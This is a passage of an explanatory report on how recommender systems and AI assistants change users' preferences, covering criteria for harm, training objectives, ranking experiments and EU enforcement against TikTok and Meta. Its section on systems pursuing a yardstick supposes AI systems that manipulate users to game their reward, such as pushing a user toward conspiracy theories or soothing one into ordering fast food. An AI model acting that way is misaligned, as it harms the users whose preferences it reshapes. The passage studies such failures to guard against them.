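Researchers in many fields ask instead what people would want under better conditions. According to Franklin and colleagues, the usual conditions are rational reflection, full information, no pressure and enough time to think. This approach is most convincing when a preference depends on a false belief. Suppose Owen enjoys the clips because he wrongly believes that most supporters of the other party want violence. Correcting that belief may stop him enjoying them. Kanwal and Tran propose a related rule that a system should not increase factual error in the beliefs that shape preferences. They exclude moral disagreements from this rule.

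Ruth, however, was not mistaken before or after her preferences changed. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) discusses such cases as genuine value change. People may change through drift, choice or a transformative experience, and their new preferences are then no better informed than the old ones. Reflection that starts from either set may simply confirm it. Preferences can also adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings, so someone may calmly endorse a restricted life after giving up on having more options.

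Even the choice of conditions is open to dispute. Franklin and colleagues note that some people feel their true preferences emerge in the emotional parts of their lives. An assessor who trusts only calm judgements assumes that these people are wrong.

### Meta-preferences

Owen may enjoy the clips and wish he didn't. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) calls this a guilty pleasure. The reverse case is someone who dislikes exercise and wishes they didn't. Meta-preferences can also concern the future. One of the authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, to avoid missing out on dishes that use them. That author would benefit from a recommender that changed this taste, and would be stuck with the dislike if the recommender kept their tastes fixed.

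Ashton and Franklin use such cases against three earlier remedies for manipulation. One serves users according to the preferences they would have had without the system, another penalises unnatural shifts, and the last stops the algorithm from using preference change as a means to its goal. All three treat shifts that users welcome the same as shifts they regret. Causal analysis can show that the feed produced both Ruth's taste and Owen's, but not that Ruth is glad of the change and Owen is not.

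The argument shows convincingly that a remedy that ignores meta-preferences will sometimes block changes that people want. It does not show that meta-preferences settle which changes count as harm, because, as Ashton and Franklin concede, a recommender could change the meta-preference first. Owen might come to see anger as proof that he cares about his country, and stop wishing to be rid of it. Ashton and Franklin argue that meta-preferences are more stable than other preferences, since a nearby fast-food restaurant changes what people want for lunch but not their wish to be healthy. They leave open how easily a recommender could change meta-preferences.

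A company could randomly assign people to an old or a new feed and ask them, before the launch and some months after, which tastes they would like to gain or lose. If approval of angry videos rises only among people on the new feed, the assessor should give more weight to the earlier answers.

Franklin and colleagues caution that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference. For example, a man who loves pop songs but feels faintly embarrassed about it because his friends are snobs is not harmed by a feed that plays those songs.

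Ashton and Franklin suggest two ways of involving users. The operator of a recommender could tell users how an item is likely to change their preferences and ask for consent, much as films carry ratings to warn viewers about their content. The operator could also show users what the system has inferred about them, such as a liking for 1970s musicals, and let them correct it. The second is much easier to carry out, because the first requires forecasting how each recommendation would change each user's preferences.

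### Objecting to the method

Suppose Ruth learns that a record company secretly paid the app to create jazz lovers. She still loves jazz and wouldn't give it up, but she may resent how she came to love it. Franklin and colleagues use the term "preference-change preference" for a preference about how one's preferences form. They cite Colburn (2011), who argues that subliminal methods interfere with autonomy because people can't understand why they have the resulting preferences.

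This kind of objection doesn't depend on the size of the effect. Velez and colleagues' covert chatbot moved support for a basic income by about one percentage point, which would count as very little harm if judged only by results. But a user who objects to secret persuasion has a complaint even if the persuasion fails.

Secrecy alone can't determine whether a preference change counts as harm. People pick up many tastes from parents and friends without noticing, and few feel wronged. Disclosure is not a complete defence either. Ashton and Franklin hold that people can be manipulated even when they know about the method and how it works.

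*Defining Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2025) offers a test that looks beyond secrecy, describing manipulation as influence that fails to respect people's capacity to reflect and deliberate. This is a working definition for thinking about policy, not statutory wording. Some of Sunstein's versions also require an intention to affect thought or action. A company that tunes its feed to win clicks meets that condition even if nobody there meant to change anyone's tastes. A good outcome does not excuse the method, since a salesman can manipulate someone into buying a car that the buyer ends up enjoying.

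Applied strictly, the test would also count against Ruth's feed, because people don't come to love a saxophone solo by deliberating. Sunstein accepts that some decisions, such as falling in love, are properly made without deliberation, and he draws on Barnhill's idea that manipulation makes people fall short of ideals for belief, desire or emotion. Anger at a real injustice can meet the ideal, but anger at a misleadingly edited clip does not. This standard distinguishes Ruth's case from Owen's better than deliberation does. However, it requires the assessor to judge which anger is warranted, and on political subjects that judgement will be contested.

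### Nudge and sludge

Another criterion is whose interest the influence serves. Thaler (2018), in *Nudge, not sludge*, writes that a good designer of choices helps people choose better "as judged by themselves", without restricting their options. His example is satellite navigation, where the driver picks a destination and the app suggests routes the driver can ignore. Sludge uses the same techniques for bad ends and makes wise decisions harder. Quartz's *Sludge takes nudge theory to new manipulative levels* quotes Thaler's two characteristics of sludge, "friction and bad intentions".

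An assessor looking for friction would notice a hidden switch for turning off personalisation, or an account that takes nine screens to delete. Sunstein (2022), in *Sludge Audits*, recommends that firms and public bodies regularly catalogue the burdens such obstacles impose. But the assessor would find nothing wrong with Owen's feed, because it made the next clip effortless to watch. Franklin and colleagues describe a wider account in which sludge can also encourage self-defeating behaviour, so it could include autoplay.

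Researchers have not agreed on how to define "nudge" and "sludge". *What is sludge?* (Newall, 2022) compares competing definitions of sludge, and *A Better Nudge Definition for Behavioral Public Policy* (2026) describes nudges as still ill-defined. It is more useful for an assessor to report the feature, its effect and who profits from it than to argue over what to call it.

Thaler's standard, "as judged by themselves", also works better for navigation than for changes in taste. A driver names the destination before setting off, but Owen never specified what he wanted to become. The feed is sludge by the standards he held when he installed the app, but he may call it a nudge a year later, once his preferences have changed.

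### When a system pursues the yardstick

A measure that works fairly well for judging a system can fail when the system is trained to score well on it. Carroll and colleagues analysed eight possible training objectives for AI systems that can influence preferences.

| Preferences that count | Attraction | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Those held at each moment | The person living the moment judges it | Rewards making people easier to please |
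| Those held at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | Rewards shaping the final judgement |
| Those held at the start | Seems to remove any reason to change people | Locks in old views, and may still change the person |
| Those that would have developed without the system | Allows for ordinary growth | Gives up on improving on that growth |
| Those held at each moment, provided they develop as they would have without the system | Rules out influence | May allow the system to do almost nothing |
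| Those held now, counting only the next step | Removes planning for later influence | Still rewards clickbait, and weakens the system |
| One set that the designers consider correct | Gives a clear target | Somebody has to choose the set |
| Every set the person could come to have | No past or future self loses | May leave inaction as the only option |

Bob's case shows the problem with counting preferences moment by moment. The first push towards conspiracy theories scores −100, because Bob still objects. Each later push scores +100, because by then he approves. After three pushes the total is +100, so the system gains by converting him.

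A person's later approval is also an unsafe test of whether a preference change was harmful, because the system can influence that approval. For example, Alice asks an assistant to help her eat healthily. If training rewards her eventual satisfaction, the assistant may learn to soothe her worries about her health and order fast food, leaving her sincerely content. A company that trains its chatbot on whether users are glad a year later gives it the same incentive.

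A system that serves only a person's initial preferences may still change that person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it won't make him happy. An assistant that serves only this ambition pushes him into poetry, and keeps pushing even after he comes to hate it (scored as −10 per step).

The objective in the last row, which Carroll and colleagues call ParetoUD, is the most cautious. It accepts a system only if the system scores at least as high as inaction under every set of preferences the person could come to have, and then chooses the best system that passes. Ruth's jazz would fail because it scores −2 an evening under her old preferences. Kanwal and Tran object that inaction always passes this test, so the rule would often recommend doing nothing.

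These small, invented cases prove that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. They are still a good reason to keep at least one measure out of training. If a company optimises its feed for users' answers to a survey about regret, the assessor should check the feed with a different measure.

### The charge of paternalism

Owen likes his evenings, and an assessor who calls them a harm seems to claim to know better than he does. Sunstein gives the usual case against paternalistic coercion, which is that people know best what fits their own values, can learn from their errors, and may have a right to make them.

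The first of these points is weaker here because it takes the person's values as given, and the feed has altered Owen's. Deferring to his current preferences means overruling the ones he had last year. The idea that people are entitled to direct their own lives also counts against a company that changes their tastes for profit. Sunstein says these considerations are also relevant to why manipulation is wrong. Recording a harm doesn't require forbidding anything, since the remedy might be a button that Owen can ignore.

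The objection does limit when the assessor can record an internality. If Owen wanted this change beforehand, still approves of it, knows how it came about and holds no false beliefs that sustain it, the assessor has no good reason to record one, however unpleasant the videos are. But his approval can't excuse harm to the strangers he insults online.

### No neutral feed

Kanwal and Tran also argue that no system that structures people's interactions is neutral. A chronological feed favours accounts that post often, a bookshop draws attention to the books on its front table, and even a survey question can shape the preference it is meant to measure. If nobody has ever had an uninfluenced taste, there seems to be no baseline to compare Owen's with.

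But the comparison needs a realistic alternative, which need not be neutral. Suppose 20% of people develop a taste for outrage after a year on the personalised feed, 12% on a chronological feed and 5% without the app. If the groups are otherwise alike, personalisation adds 8 percentage points and the whole product adds 15. The first figure helps a company choose a ranking policy, and the second helps a school decide whether to recommend the app. Kanwal and Tran suggest that for educational software the right comparison may be a human tutor.

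The moral baseline therefore depends on the decision at hand, and the assessor has to state which baseline they are using. This concedes part of the objection, because the assessor can no longer say how much the feed has distorted Owen's "real" preferences. They can still say that another available design would have changed his preferences less, or in a direction he would have preferred.

### Judging without settling the philosophy

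1. Record harm to other people separately, and count it whatever the user thinks of the change.
2. Check that the change is real by asking the same people again some weeks later. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate changes in moral preferences from others that a designer might ignore, and argues that handling either requires understanding the mechanism.
3. Name the baseline, and give the result for a second one if the data allow.
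4. Before launch, ask users which tastes they would like to gain or lose and which kinds of influence they would accept. Repeat the questions later.
5. Apply every yardstick to each group of users without averaging the groups, so that Ruth's pleasure does not cancel Owen's regret.
6. Act where the yardsticks agree. Where they disagree and nobody else suffers, leave the choice to users, give them a control, and publish the disagreement.

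Suppose Ruth had always wanted to understand jazz, while Owen had wanted calmer evenings and still does. Neither would have changed without the feed.

| Yardstick | Ruth | Owen |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences before exposure | Against | Against |
| Preferences without the system | Against | Against |
| Preferences on reflection | For | Against |
| Meta-preferences | For | Against |
| Preferences about how tastes form | For: she is happy for a feed to introduce her to music | Against: he never wanted a feed to work on his temper |

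The company should change Owen's feed and leave Ruth's alone. Suppose that across a whole platform, 1,000 users have acquired a taste for angry videos. The change is harmful by every yardstick for 600 of them. The other 400 would not have chosen it beforehand but are now glad of it. The assessor should report 600 harmful shifts, state that the figure would be 1,000 by the users' old preferences, and explain why they chose the lower figure.

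## Changing the system and checking that the change works

The company wants to reduce the arguments in Owen's feed without taking away Ruth's jazz. The right change depends on why his feed filled with arguments. Turning off autoplay may be enough if he watches whatever plays next, but it will do much less if the ranking policy gets more clicks by making him angrier.

| Cause | Change to try | What may remain |
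|---|---|---|
| Choice architecture | Turn off autoplay, or add a prompt or timer | Tastes the user has already acquired |
| Feedback loop | Show a wider range of items, some at random | A topic the user has come to prefer |
| Long-horizon optimisation | Shorten the horizon, or stop rewarding preference change | Drift as a side effect |
| Engagement as the target | Rank by stated preferences or by qualities of the post | Harm that users don't mind doing to others |
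| User approval | Give ratings less weight | Flattery learned from sample answers |
| Stored user profile | Leave the profile out when the user asks for a judgement | Flattery that doesn't depend on the profile |

### Removing the reward for changing people

A system rewarded only for the next click gets no extra reward for provoking a user now to collect more clicks later. For this to work, the company must also use short trials when choosing between versions, because longer trials may favour versions that provoke users in this way. Users' tastes can still drift, as they did under the myopic policy in Carroll and colleagues' simulation. Rewarding only the next click also leaves out good long-term effects, such as a user returning because last week's recommendations were useful.

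*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes keeping the long horizon but ignoring one route to the reward. A recommender system can be drawn as a diagram with four boxes: the recommendation, the user's loyalty to the service, the user's preferences, and the reward, which is clicks. Arrows run from the recommendation to loyalty and from loyalty to clicks, because people who get good recommendations come back. Arrows also run from the recommendation to preferences and from preferences to clicks, because a user whose tastes have changed may click more. A last arrow runs from loyalty to preferences, because frequent visitors see more recommendations.

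The system has an incentive to control preferences if a path leads from the recommendation through preferences to the reward. The remedy cuts both arrows that lead into preferences. The cut applies only to the calculation of the training score, since recommendations will still affect real users:

score of a recommendation = expected reward if the user gets this recommendation but has the preferences that a default recommendation would have produced

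Designers can estimate those default preferences by simulating a policy they trust, by applying a rule for how tastes usually develop, or by freezing the user's present tastes. The earlier news recommender showed a left-leaning user eight right-wing articles as provocation, then 22 left-wing ones. This plan brought 17.3 clicks because the provocation raised the click rate for left-wing articles from 40% to 75%. With frozen tastes, the rate stays at 40% and the plan scores only 9.6 (0.8 from the right-wing articles and 8.8 from the left-wing ones). Showing 30 left-wing articles scores 12, so provoking the user no longer improves the score. The penalty on preference shifts used in forecasting is more lenient here, since a third of its score still comes from the preferences the system has induced.

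The system can still take advantage of changes it didn't plan. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' tests, a program has to reach an ice cream before it melts, and a person blocks the short path. An ordinary program pushes the person into the river. One trained with the new score takes the long way round, but if the person ends up in the river by accident, it uses the short path. Similarly, a recommender trained this way would have no incentive to make Owen angry, but it would keep recommending things that appeal to the anger he already has.

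Farquhar and colleagues also tried the method in Krueger and colleagues' toy news recommender, where users grow more interested in whatever they see. All three ways of estimating default preferences slowed the drift but didn't stop it, with little loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and an accurate recommender causes more because it shows people the same topics more often. The method is therefore safe only where unplanned side effects are harmless. If the arguments Owen finds most interesting also make him angrier, removing the incentive won't stop the recommender from making him angrier.

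No experiment can measure the score over more than one step, because nobody can observe a user who receives one series of recommendations but has the tastes that a different series would have produced. The company has to simulate the user instead, which involves all the difficulties of forecasting. It also has to decide which parts of a person's mind the system may not use to get clicks, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision.

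### Ranking by what people say they want

A company can also change what the system counts as success. Milli and colleagues compared the first ten tweets in each participant's engagement-based feed with the ten latest tweets from accounts the participant followed. The table shows how the engagement-based feed differed, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 |
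| Hostility to a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political ones only | −0.18 |

They then built a third feed from the same tweets, about 20 per person. A tweet scored 1 if the person wanted to see others like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not, and the ten highest-scoring tweets made up the feed. These tweets were less angry, partisan and hostile than those in the engagement-based feed.

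The new feed was less partisan almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, but hostility towards the other side stayed about the same, because readers had only asked for fewer attacks on themselves. Using stated preferences may therefore reduce an internality but leave the externality in place. Milli and colleagues partly remedied this by ranking the less hostile tweet higher when a reader wanted two tweets equally. This greatly reduced hostility towards the other side without adding more tweets from the reader's own side.

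Nobody used either of these feeds, since the researchers assembled them from survey answers. About half the tweets came from the engagement algorithm, so the pool may have contained few civil posts from opponents. A platform would have a far larger pool of posts, but it would have far fewer survey answers than clicks. Using survey answers in ranking need not drive users away, however. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven large platforms, who agreed that it can improve retention.

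Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, did change real feeds, for up to six months around the American election of 2024. A browser extension altered what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X, using one of five new ranking methods or none:

- Two methods moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion and curiosity, and one of these also moved down insults and outrage.
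- Two replaced political posts, either with ones likely to interest both parties or with ones that broke party stereotypes.
- The last added news from 95 credible outlets.

Across all five methods, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 points out of 100, partly because people felt less warmly towards their own. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. People reported slightly worse experiences (−0.038 standard deviations), mainly with the added news and the posts that broke stereotypes. Well-being, news knowledge and support for partisan violence did not clearly change.

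The most promising method, which moved constructive posts up and outrage down, reduced polarization by 0.042 standard deviations without a clear loss in users' experience. The evidence is thin, though. The overall polarization result passed the usual 5% threshold, but the study had ten main outcomes, and ten independent tests of ineffective changes would produce at least one such result about 40% of the time. The estimates for all five methods were in the same direction, which gives the result some support. The extension worked only on computers, so a platform that changed its phone app as well might see a larger effect.

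### Limiting drift and giving users control

Two recent proposals try to limit drift directly. In *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025) rely on users to limit their own drift. In their model, users cut their probability of clicking each time they find that their opinion has moved more than a set amount from where it started. Someone who starts at 80% and halves it each time is down to 10% after three cuts. This limits drift better than clicking at a constant rate. But if the recommendations and friends' opinions stay far from the user's own, the probability falls towards zero, so the user in effect stops using the recommender. Friends who keep clicking still pass on its influence. The policy also requires people to notice their own drift, and Owen may not regard his as a problem.

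*Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes changing the recommender to take into account people within a chosen number of steps from the user in their social network. Including more distant connections reduces the clustering of opinions but also makes users less satisfied, so the designer has to balance the two. Both proposals rest on mathematical models of how opinions change, so a company that adopted either would still need to test it on its own users.

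Prompts, timers and controls can be added without changing the ranking policy. The voluntary limits in Allcott and colleagues' experiment cut use by 16%, so timers can work for people who want them. Controls over content are harder to get right. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) tested two kinds of feed against a baseline, one built from an interview about what the person wanted and one that the person specified by hand. Participants approved of 56% of the posts in the interview-based feeds and disapproved of 22%, compared with 50% and 28% in the baseline feed. The feeds specified by hand were not reliably better than the baseline.

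User satisfaction is a poor test of whether a control works. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) cites evidence that users can be satisfied with controls that have no effect and may not notice when a control has a large one. An assessor should therefore compare a user's feed before and after they use the control.

### A sleep reminder that increased late-night use

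In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms tried to get people to put their phones down at night. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded friendly videos, mostly under 30 seconds long, telling viewers it was late and time to sleep. Luo and colleagues studied the campaign as a randomised experiment.

From 29 April to 6 May, the platform assigned 10% of its users to a boosted group and left the other 90% on the ordinary feed as a control group. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it added a fixed amount to the ranking scores of the reminder videos for the boosted group. Each user's boost ended once a reminder had appeared in their feed. A typical user receives about 400 videos a day, so the campaign directly changed at most one of them. Luo and colleagues analysed 100,000 users from each group. About 18.5% of the boosted group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group.

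During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the boosted group, and total use was 2.18% higher. The next table shows both effects over time, using weekly totals, so its figures for the first week differ slightly from these.

| Period | Late-night use | Total use |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign week | +13.8% | +2.1% |
| 1 week later | +6.9% | +0.9% |
| 4 weeks later | +5.0% | +0.9% |
| 6 weeks later | +4.8% | +0.9% |
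| 8 weeks later | +3.6% | No clear difference |

The late-night effect is statistically clear throughout. The later rise in total use is less certain, and in some weeks it is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

Most of the boosted group never saw a reminder, so the effect on those who did must have been much larger than the group's average. Luo and colleagues estimate that late-night use rose by 93% among people who saw a reminder only because of the boost. This is a surprisingly large effect for one short video, and the estimate assumes that the boost affected nobody else. The reminders may have worked for some people. Among those who hadn't used the app at night in the week before, late-night use was about 2% lower with the boost, though this difference is also not statistically significant at the 5% level.

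### Did the algorithm learn, or did the users?

Luo and colleagues argue that the platform had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos. It showed those users few such videos, so it got little evidence that it was wrong. The reminders produced new responses, the algorithm learned from those responses, and the feed became more engaging after the boost had ended.

A simplified version of their model shows how a brief campaign could do this. Suppose a user's true liking for a topic is 0.6, the system's estimate is 0.2, and the platform changes its policy only if the estimate moves by more than 0.1. New data move the estimate part of the way to the truth:

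new estimate = (1 − w) × old estimate + w × true liking

Here w is the weight of the new evidence. Routine viewing provides little evidence about a topic the user rarely sees, so w might be 0.1. The estimate then rises to 0.24, and the policy stays the same. If the campaign raises w to 0.5, the estimate rises to 0.4 and the policy changes. The threshold is a simplification by Luo and colleagues, not something they observed in the platform's software.

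Their best evidence is what the app recommended over the next eight weeks. The share of recommendations rose by 3.9% for games and 2.5% for anime, and fell by 2.4% for books. Across 38 categories, those that had often appeared alongside celebrity content in people's feeds tended to gain most. Viewing of live streams, which the boosted ranking didn't control, didn't rise. That counts against the idea that the celebrities simply made people fonder of the platform.

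These shifts are small. Games rose by 3.9%, from 3.92% of the feed to about 4.07%. Celebrity videos rose by only 0.6%, from 2.03% to 2.04%, which is odd if the algorithm had discovered an unmet demand for them. That explanation also predicts larger effects on users whose tastes the platform knew less well. The estimates are highest for people who had previously received a moderate amount of celebrity content, but the differences between groups are not statistically clear.

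Luo and colleagues consider several rival explanations. If the videos had persuaded people to stay up, or attracted them by being new, the effect should have faded quickly and stayed close to the videos themselves. Advertising is harder to rule out, because seeing a celebrity can create a lasting interest in related content. To test for an advertising effect, they looked at the share of recommended videos that people watched. It rose in almost every category, and did not clearly rise more in those close to celebrity content. They infer that the algorithm had become better at choosing videos within each category, though a general increase in people's willingness to watch would produce the same pattern.

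Habit is the most serious alternative explanation. Someone who stays up late for a week may keep doing so, and Allcott and colleagues found that changes in app use can outlast their cause by weeks. Luo and colleagues argue that habit would repeat old viewing patterns instead of changing the mix of topics. But the ranking takes the time of day into account, and people may want more games and fewer books at two in the morning. If so, a habit of staying up would also change the mix. Comparing the two groups' feeds at the same hour would help separate these explanations.

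The experiment shows that the campaign increased late-night use, and retraining is a plausible reason the increase lasted. Epstein and colleagues suspect a similar loop on X, in which Democrats reply to posts they oppose and the algorithm shows them more such posts, but they too call for a causal test. The platform that ran the campaign could have run such a test by keeping responses to the reminders out of the training data for a random half of the boosted users. If late-night use had stayed high only in the other half, the algorithm's learning would have been the cause.

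### How to check a change

The same checks apply whether a company changes its system voluntarily or because a regulator demands it.

The first step is to keep a control group on the old version, with its own training data if possible. Otherwise, clicks from the new version also train the system that serves the control group, and the two feeds influence each other. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call this "symbiosis bias" and found it in a large test on a global recommender. Separating the data reduces the bias but leaves each version with less training data. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) proposes a compromise, keeping the pooled data but weighting each record by how likely it was to come from each group. Neither method stops people in the control group from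 responding to posts that their friends in the other group have liked, a problem that *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) describes. In the sleep experiment, shared training probably made the effect look smaller than it was, because it would have pushed both groups in the same direction.

Next, evaluators should keep measuring after a temporary change ends, and follow a permanent one until its effects settle. In their ranking experiment, Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that users take about three months to adjust to a new algorithm. In the sleep campaign, a count of people who watched the reminders would have looked like success, and a one-week trial would have revealed the rise in late-night use but not that it lasted two months. Ending a change may not reverse its effects. For example, switching off X's algorithmic feed did not reverse the shift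 in political attitudes.

The company should then examine what the retrained system recommends, separately from what people choose to watch. For Owen, it should count the angry videos among his recommendations before the change, a week after it and three months after it. If the number falls and then rises again, the system may be relearning the old pattern from his clicks. If he clicks on fewer angry videos while his recommendations stay the same, that would suggest that he has changed.

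The final check is whether effects have moved elsewhere. Late-night viewing can move to the afternoon, another app or another kind of video. In the sleep experiment, total use also rose, so people weren't simply watching later. In the Chicago challenge, students replaced most of the time they saved on TikTok and Instagram with other social apps. Some of the extra time on X in Stray and colleagues' experiment may likewise have come from Facebook and Reddit, which X's own figures would not show. The platform's logs in the sleep experiment also couldn't show whether anyone slept less. To find out, researchers would have had to ask a sample of users when they fell asleep, and ask the people living with them whether the videos kept them awake too.

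## Applying the laws in force

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which also gives researchers access to platform data, requires the largest platforms to look for side effects like these and reduce them. Other laws, in the EU and elsewhere, ban particular techniques or kinds of feed. The laws differ in whose harm counts and in how much a regulator has to prove, so a feed can break one law while complying with another.

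### What the Digital Services Act asks of large platforms

Articles 34 and 35, like the rules on data access, apply only to very large platforms and search engines. Article 34 requires these companies to assess, every year, the "systemic risks" that arise from the design, functioning or use of their services. Lievens, Shala and Verdoodt list the four categories in Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026):

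- the spread of illegal content
- negative effects on fundamental rights, including the rights of the child
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health and minors, and serious harm to a person's physical and mental well-being

Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks, which may include changing the interface or the recommender.

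These categories can include harm to people without an account. The Act also covers services other than social media, including Google Maps and ChatGPT. Residents of a side street could argue that a navigation app damages public health by disturbing their sleep. They would have to show that the damage is systemic, though, and the Act sets no threshold for that, such as a number of residents affected. In *Amazon EU Sarl v Commission* (2025), the EU's General Court rejected Amazon's request to annul its shop's designation as a very large platform. Julian Morgan writes in Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) that the court treated systemic risk as large-scale risk to society and declined to adopt the measurable criteria of financial regulation.

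Article 38 is much more precise. Very large platforms must offer at least one option for each recommender "which is not based on profiling", as quoted in Prighter's *Article 38 Recommender systems*. Profiling means automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict their interests. A chronological feed or a list of the day's most popular videos would qualify. Amazon contested this obligation as well, and EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, has filed a complaint about YouTube's option.

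The option of a non-personalised feed doesn't have to be the default, so it does little for people who never change their settings. It may also come too late. Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X suggests that leaving a personalised feed doesn't undo its earlier effects.

### February 2026: TikTok's addictive design

On 6 February 2026 the Commission issued a preliminary finding against TikTok. Such a finding is a provisional view that a company has broken the law, and the company may inspect the evidence and reply before the Commission decides. *Addictive design on online platforms* (Negreiro and Anaç, 2026) describes the TikTok finding as the first enforcement action aimed at a platform's harmful architecture rather than at illegal content, data protection or competition.

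The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) names four features: infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender. The Commission argues that some of these features constantly reward users with new content, which feeds the urge to keep scrolling and puts the brain into "autopilot mode". It also found that TikTok's risk assessment disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. It considered the existing safeguards weak because users can easily dismiss the screen-time tools, and parental controls require time and skill from parents.

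The Commission wants TikTok to disable infinite scroll "over time", introduce effective screen-time breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that TikTok told Tech Policy Press the findings were a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction" of its platform. The company promised to challenge them by every available means.

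The Commission relied on TikTok's risk reports, internal data and documents, and answers to questions, as well as a review of published research and interviews with experts, including experts on behavioural addiction. This is a sensible mix, but the announcement contains no figures and the findings were still unpublished in March, so outsiders couldn't tell how much less people would use TikTok without infinite scroll. The claim that the screen-time tools fail can also be tested. Timers worked in Allcott and colleagues' experiment, and TikTok could show whether its own do by offering them to a random half of users and publishing the difference in use.

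### July 2026: Facebook and Instagram

On 10 July the Commission reached much the same preliminary view of Meta. *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (European Commission, 2026) names the same four features and relies on the same kinds of evidence. In the Commission's view, Meta disregarded information about minors' use at night and about how optimising formats such as reels and stories could lead to excessive use. The Commission also found Meta's time-management tools easy to dismiss, including those on by default for teenagers, and saw little value in tips and links on a separate "safety centre" page.

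The Commission asked Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective breaks, and make its recommender "less engagement-oriented". Meta replied by pointing to its Teen Accounts, which have a night-time block and a 15-minute cap (Le360, *EU tells Meta to change Facebook, Instagram's 'addictive' features*, 2026). The Commission and Meta therefore disagree about whether existing tools reduce use, which an experiment could test.

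The request about the recommender is harder to check. A company could make its feed less engagement-oriented by lowering the weight of a predicted reply from 27 to 20, and users might not notice any difference. A usable requirement would specify an outcome, such as minutes of use after midnight, and the expected size of the change.

### November 2026: TikTok's "rabbit holes"

The third finding, on 6 November, concerns what TikTok's "For You" feed recommends. The more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed shows, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*. The Commission calls the result a "rabbit hole" and considers it harmful when the videos are about, for example, sadness, isolation or body image. This is the same feedback loop as in the boxing and gardening example, but these subjects can do more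 damage.

*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that, according to officials, no EU regulator had directly challenged the engagement-based recommender of a major social media platform until the TikTok case. Investigators chose to study videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's own rules, such as "what I eat in a day". One such video may be harmless, but hundreds in a row might do harm. The investigators obtained internal documents and data, and analysed about 20,000 videos with psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. One official said they had enough information without the exact algorithm.

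TikTok already has tools against repetition, but the Commission found that the "dispersion" techniques meant to vary the feed are ineffective, that refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and that the "not interested" button stops working after a while. According to the press release quoted in Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026), the algorithm gives viewing time priority over a user's choice to see less of something. The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on explicit preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal, make controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly. Chan's *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (2026) reports that TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users "direct and intuitive control".

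*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines TikTok's published risk report for 2025, which supports part of the Commission's case. In it, TikTok acknowledges that repeated viewing of "Concentrated Content" can harm well-being even when every video complies with the rules. But it gives one set of ratings to a broad category that also includes extended use and social comparison, with the risk rated "Medium-High" before safeguards and "Medium" after them. To support the lower rating, TikTok cites removals of videos that broke its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. Dispersion works on videos that TikTok does not remove, so these figures don't show whether someone still gets a fifth video on the same theme. TikTok judged its user controls by how many people adopted them, which doesn't show their effect either.

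A better test would take users who have just watched three dieting videos to the end, turn dispersion on for a random half of them, and count how many of each user's next 100 recommendations are about dieting. If the average was 30 without dispersion and 28 with it, the tool would be working but achieving almost nothing.

TikTok may already have data of this kind. Martin cites an internal review, reported by Bloomberg, that found the company had withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure from a control group of about 10% of users. The group included a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. This sequence of events can't establish what caused the death, but it shows that the advice to keep a control group on the old version can be dangerous. A company with reason to expect serious harm should set a rule in advance for ending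 the trial early.

The Commission has stronger evidence of exposure than of harm. Counting videos can show that the feed keeps serving similar ones, but not that it lowers people's mood, because people who already feel low may seek out sad videos. The officials keep their testing methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them. Outside researchers therefore can't repeat the tests, though TikTok can examine the case file.

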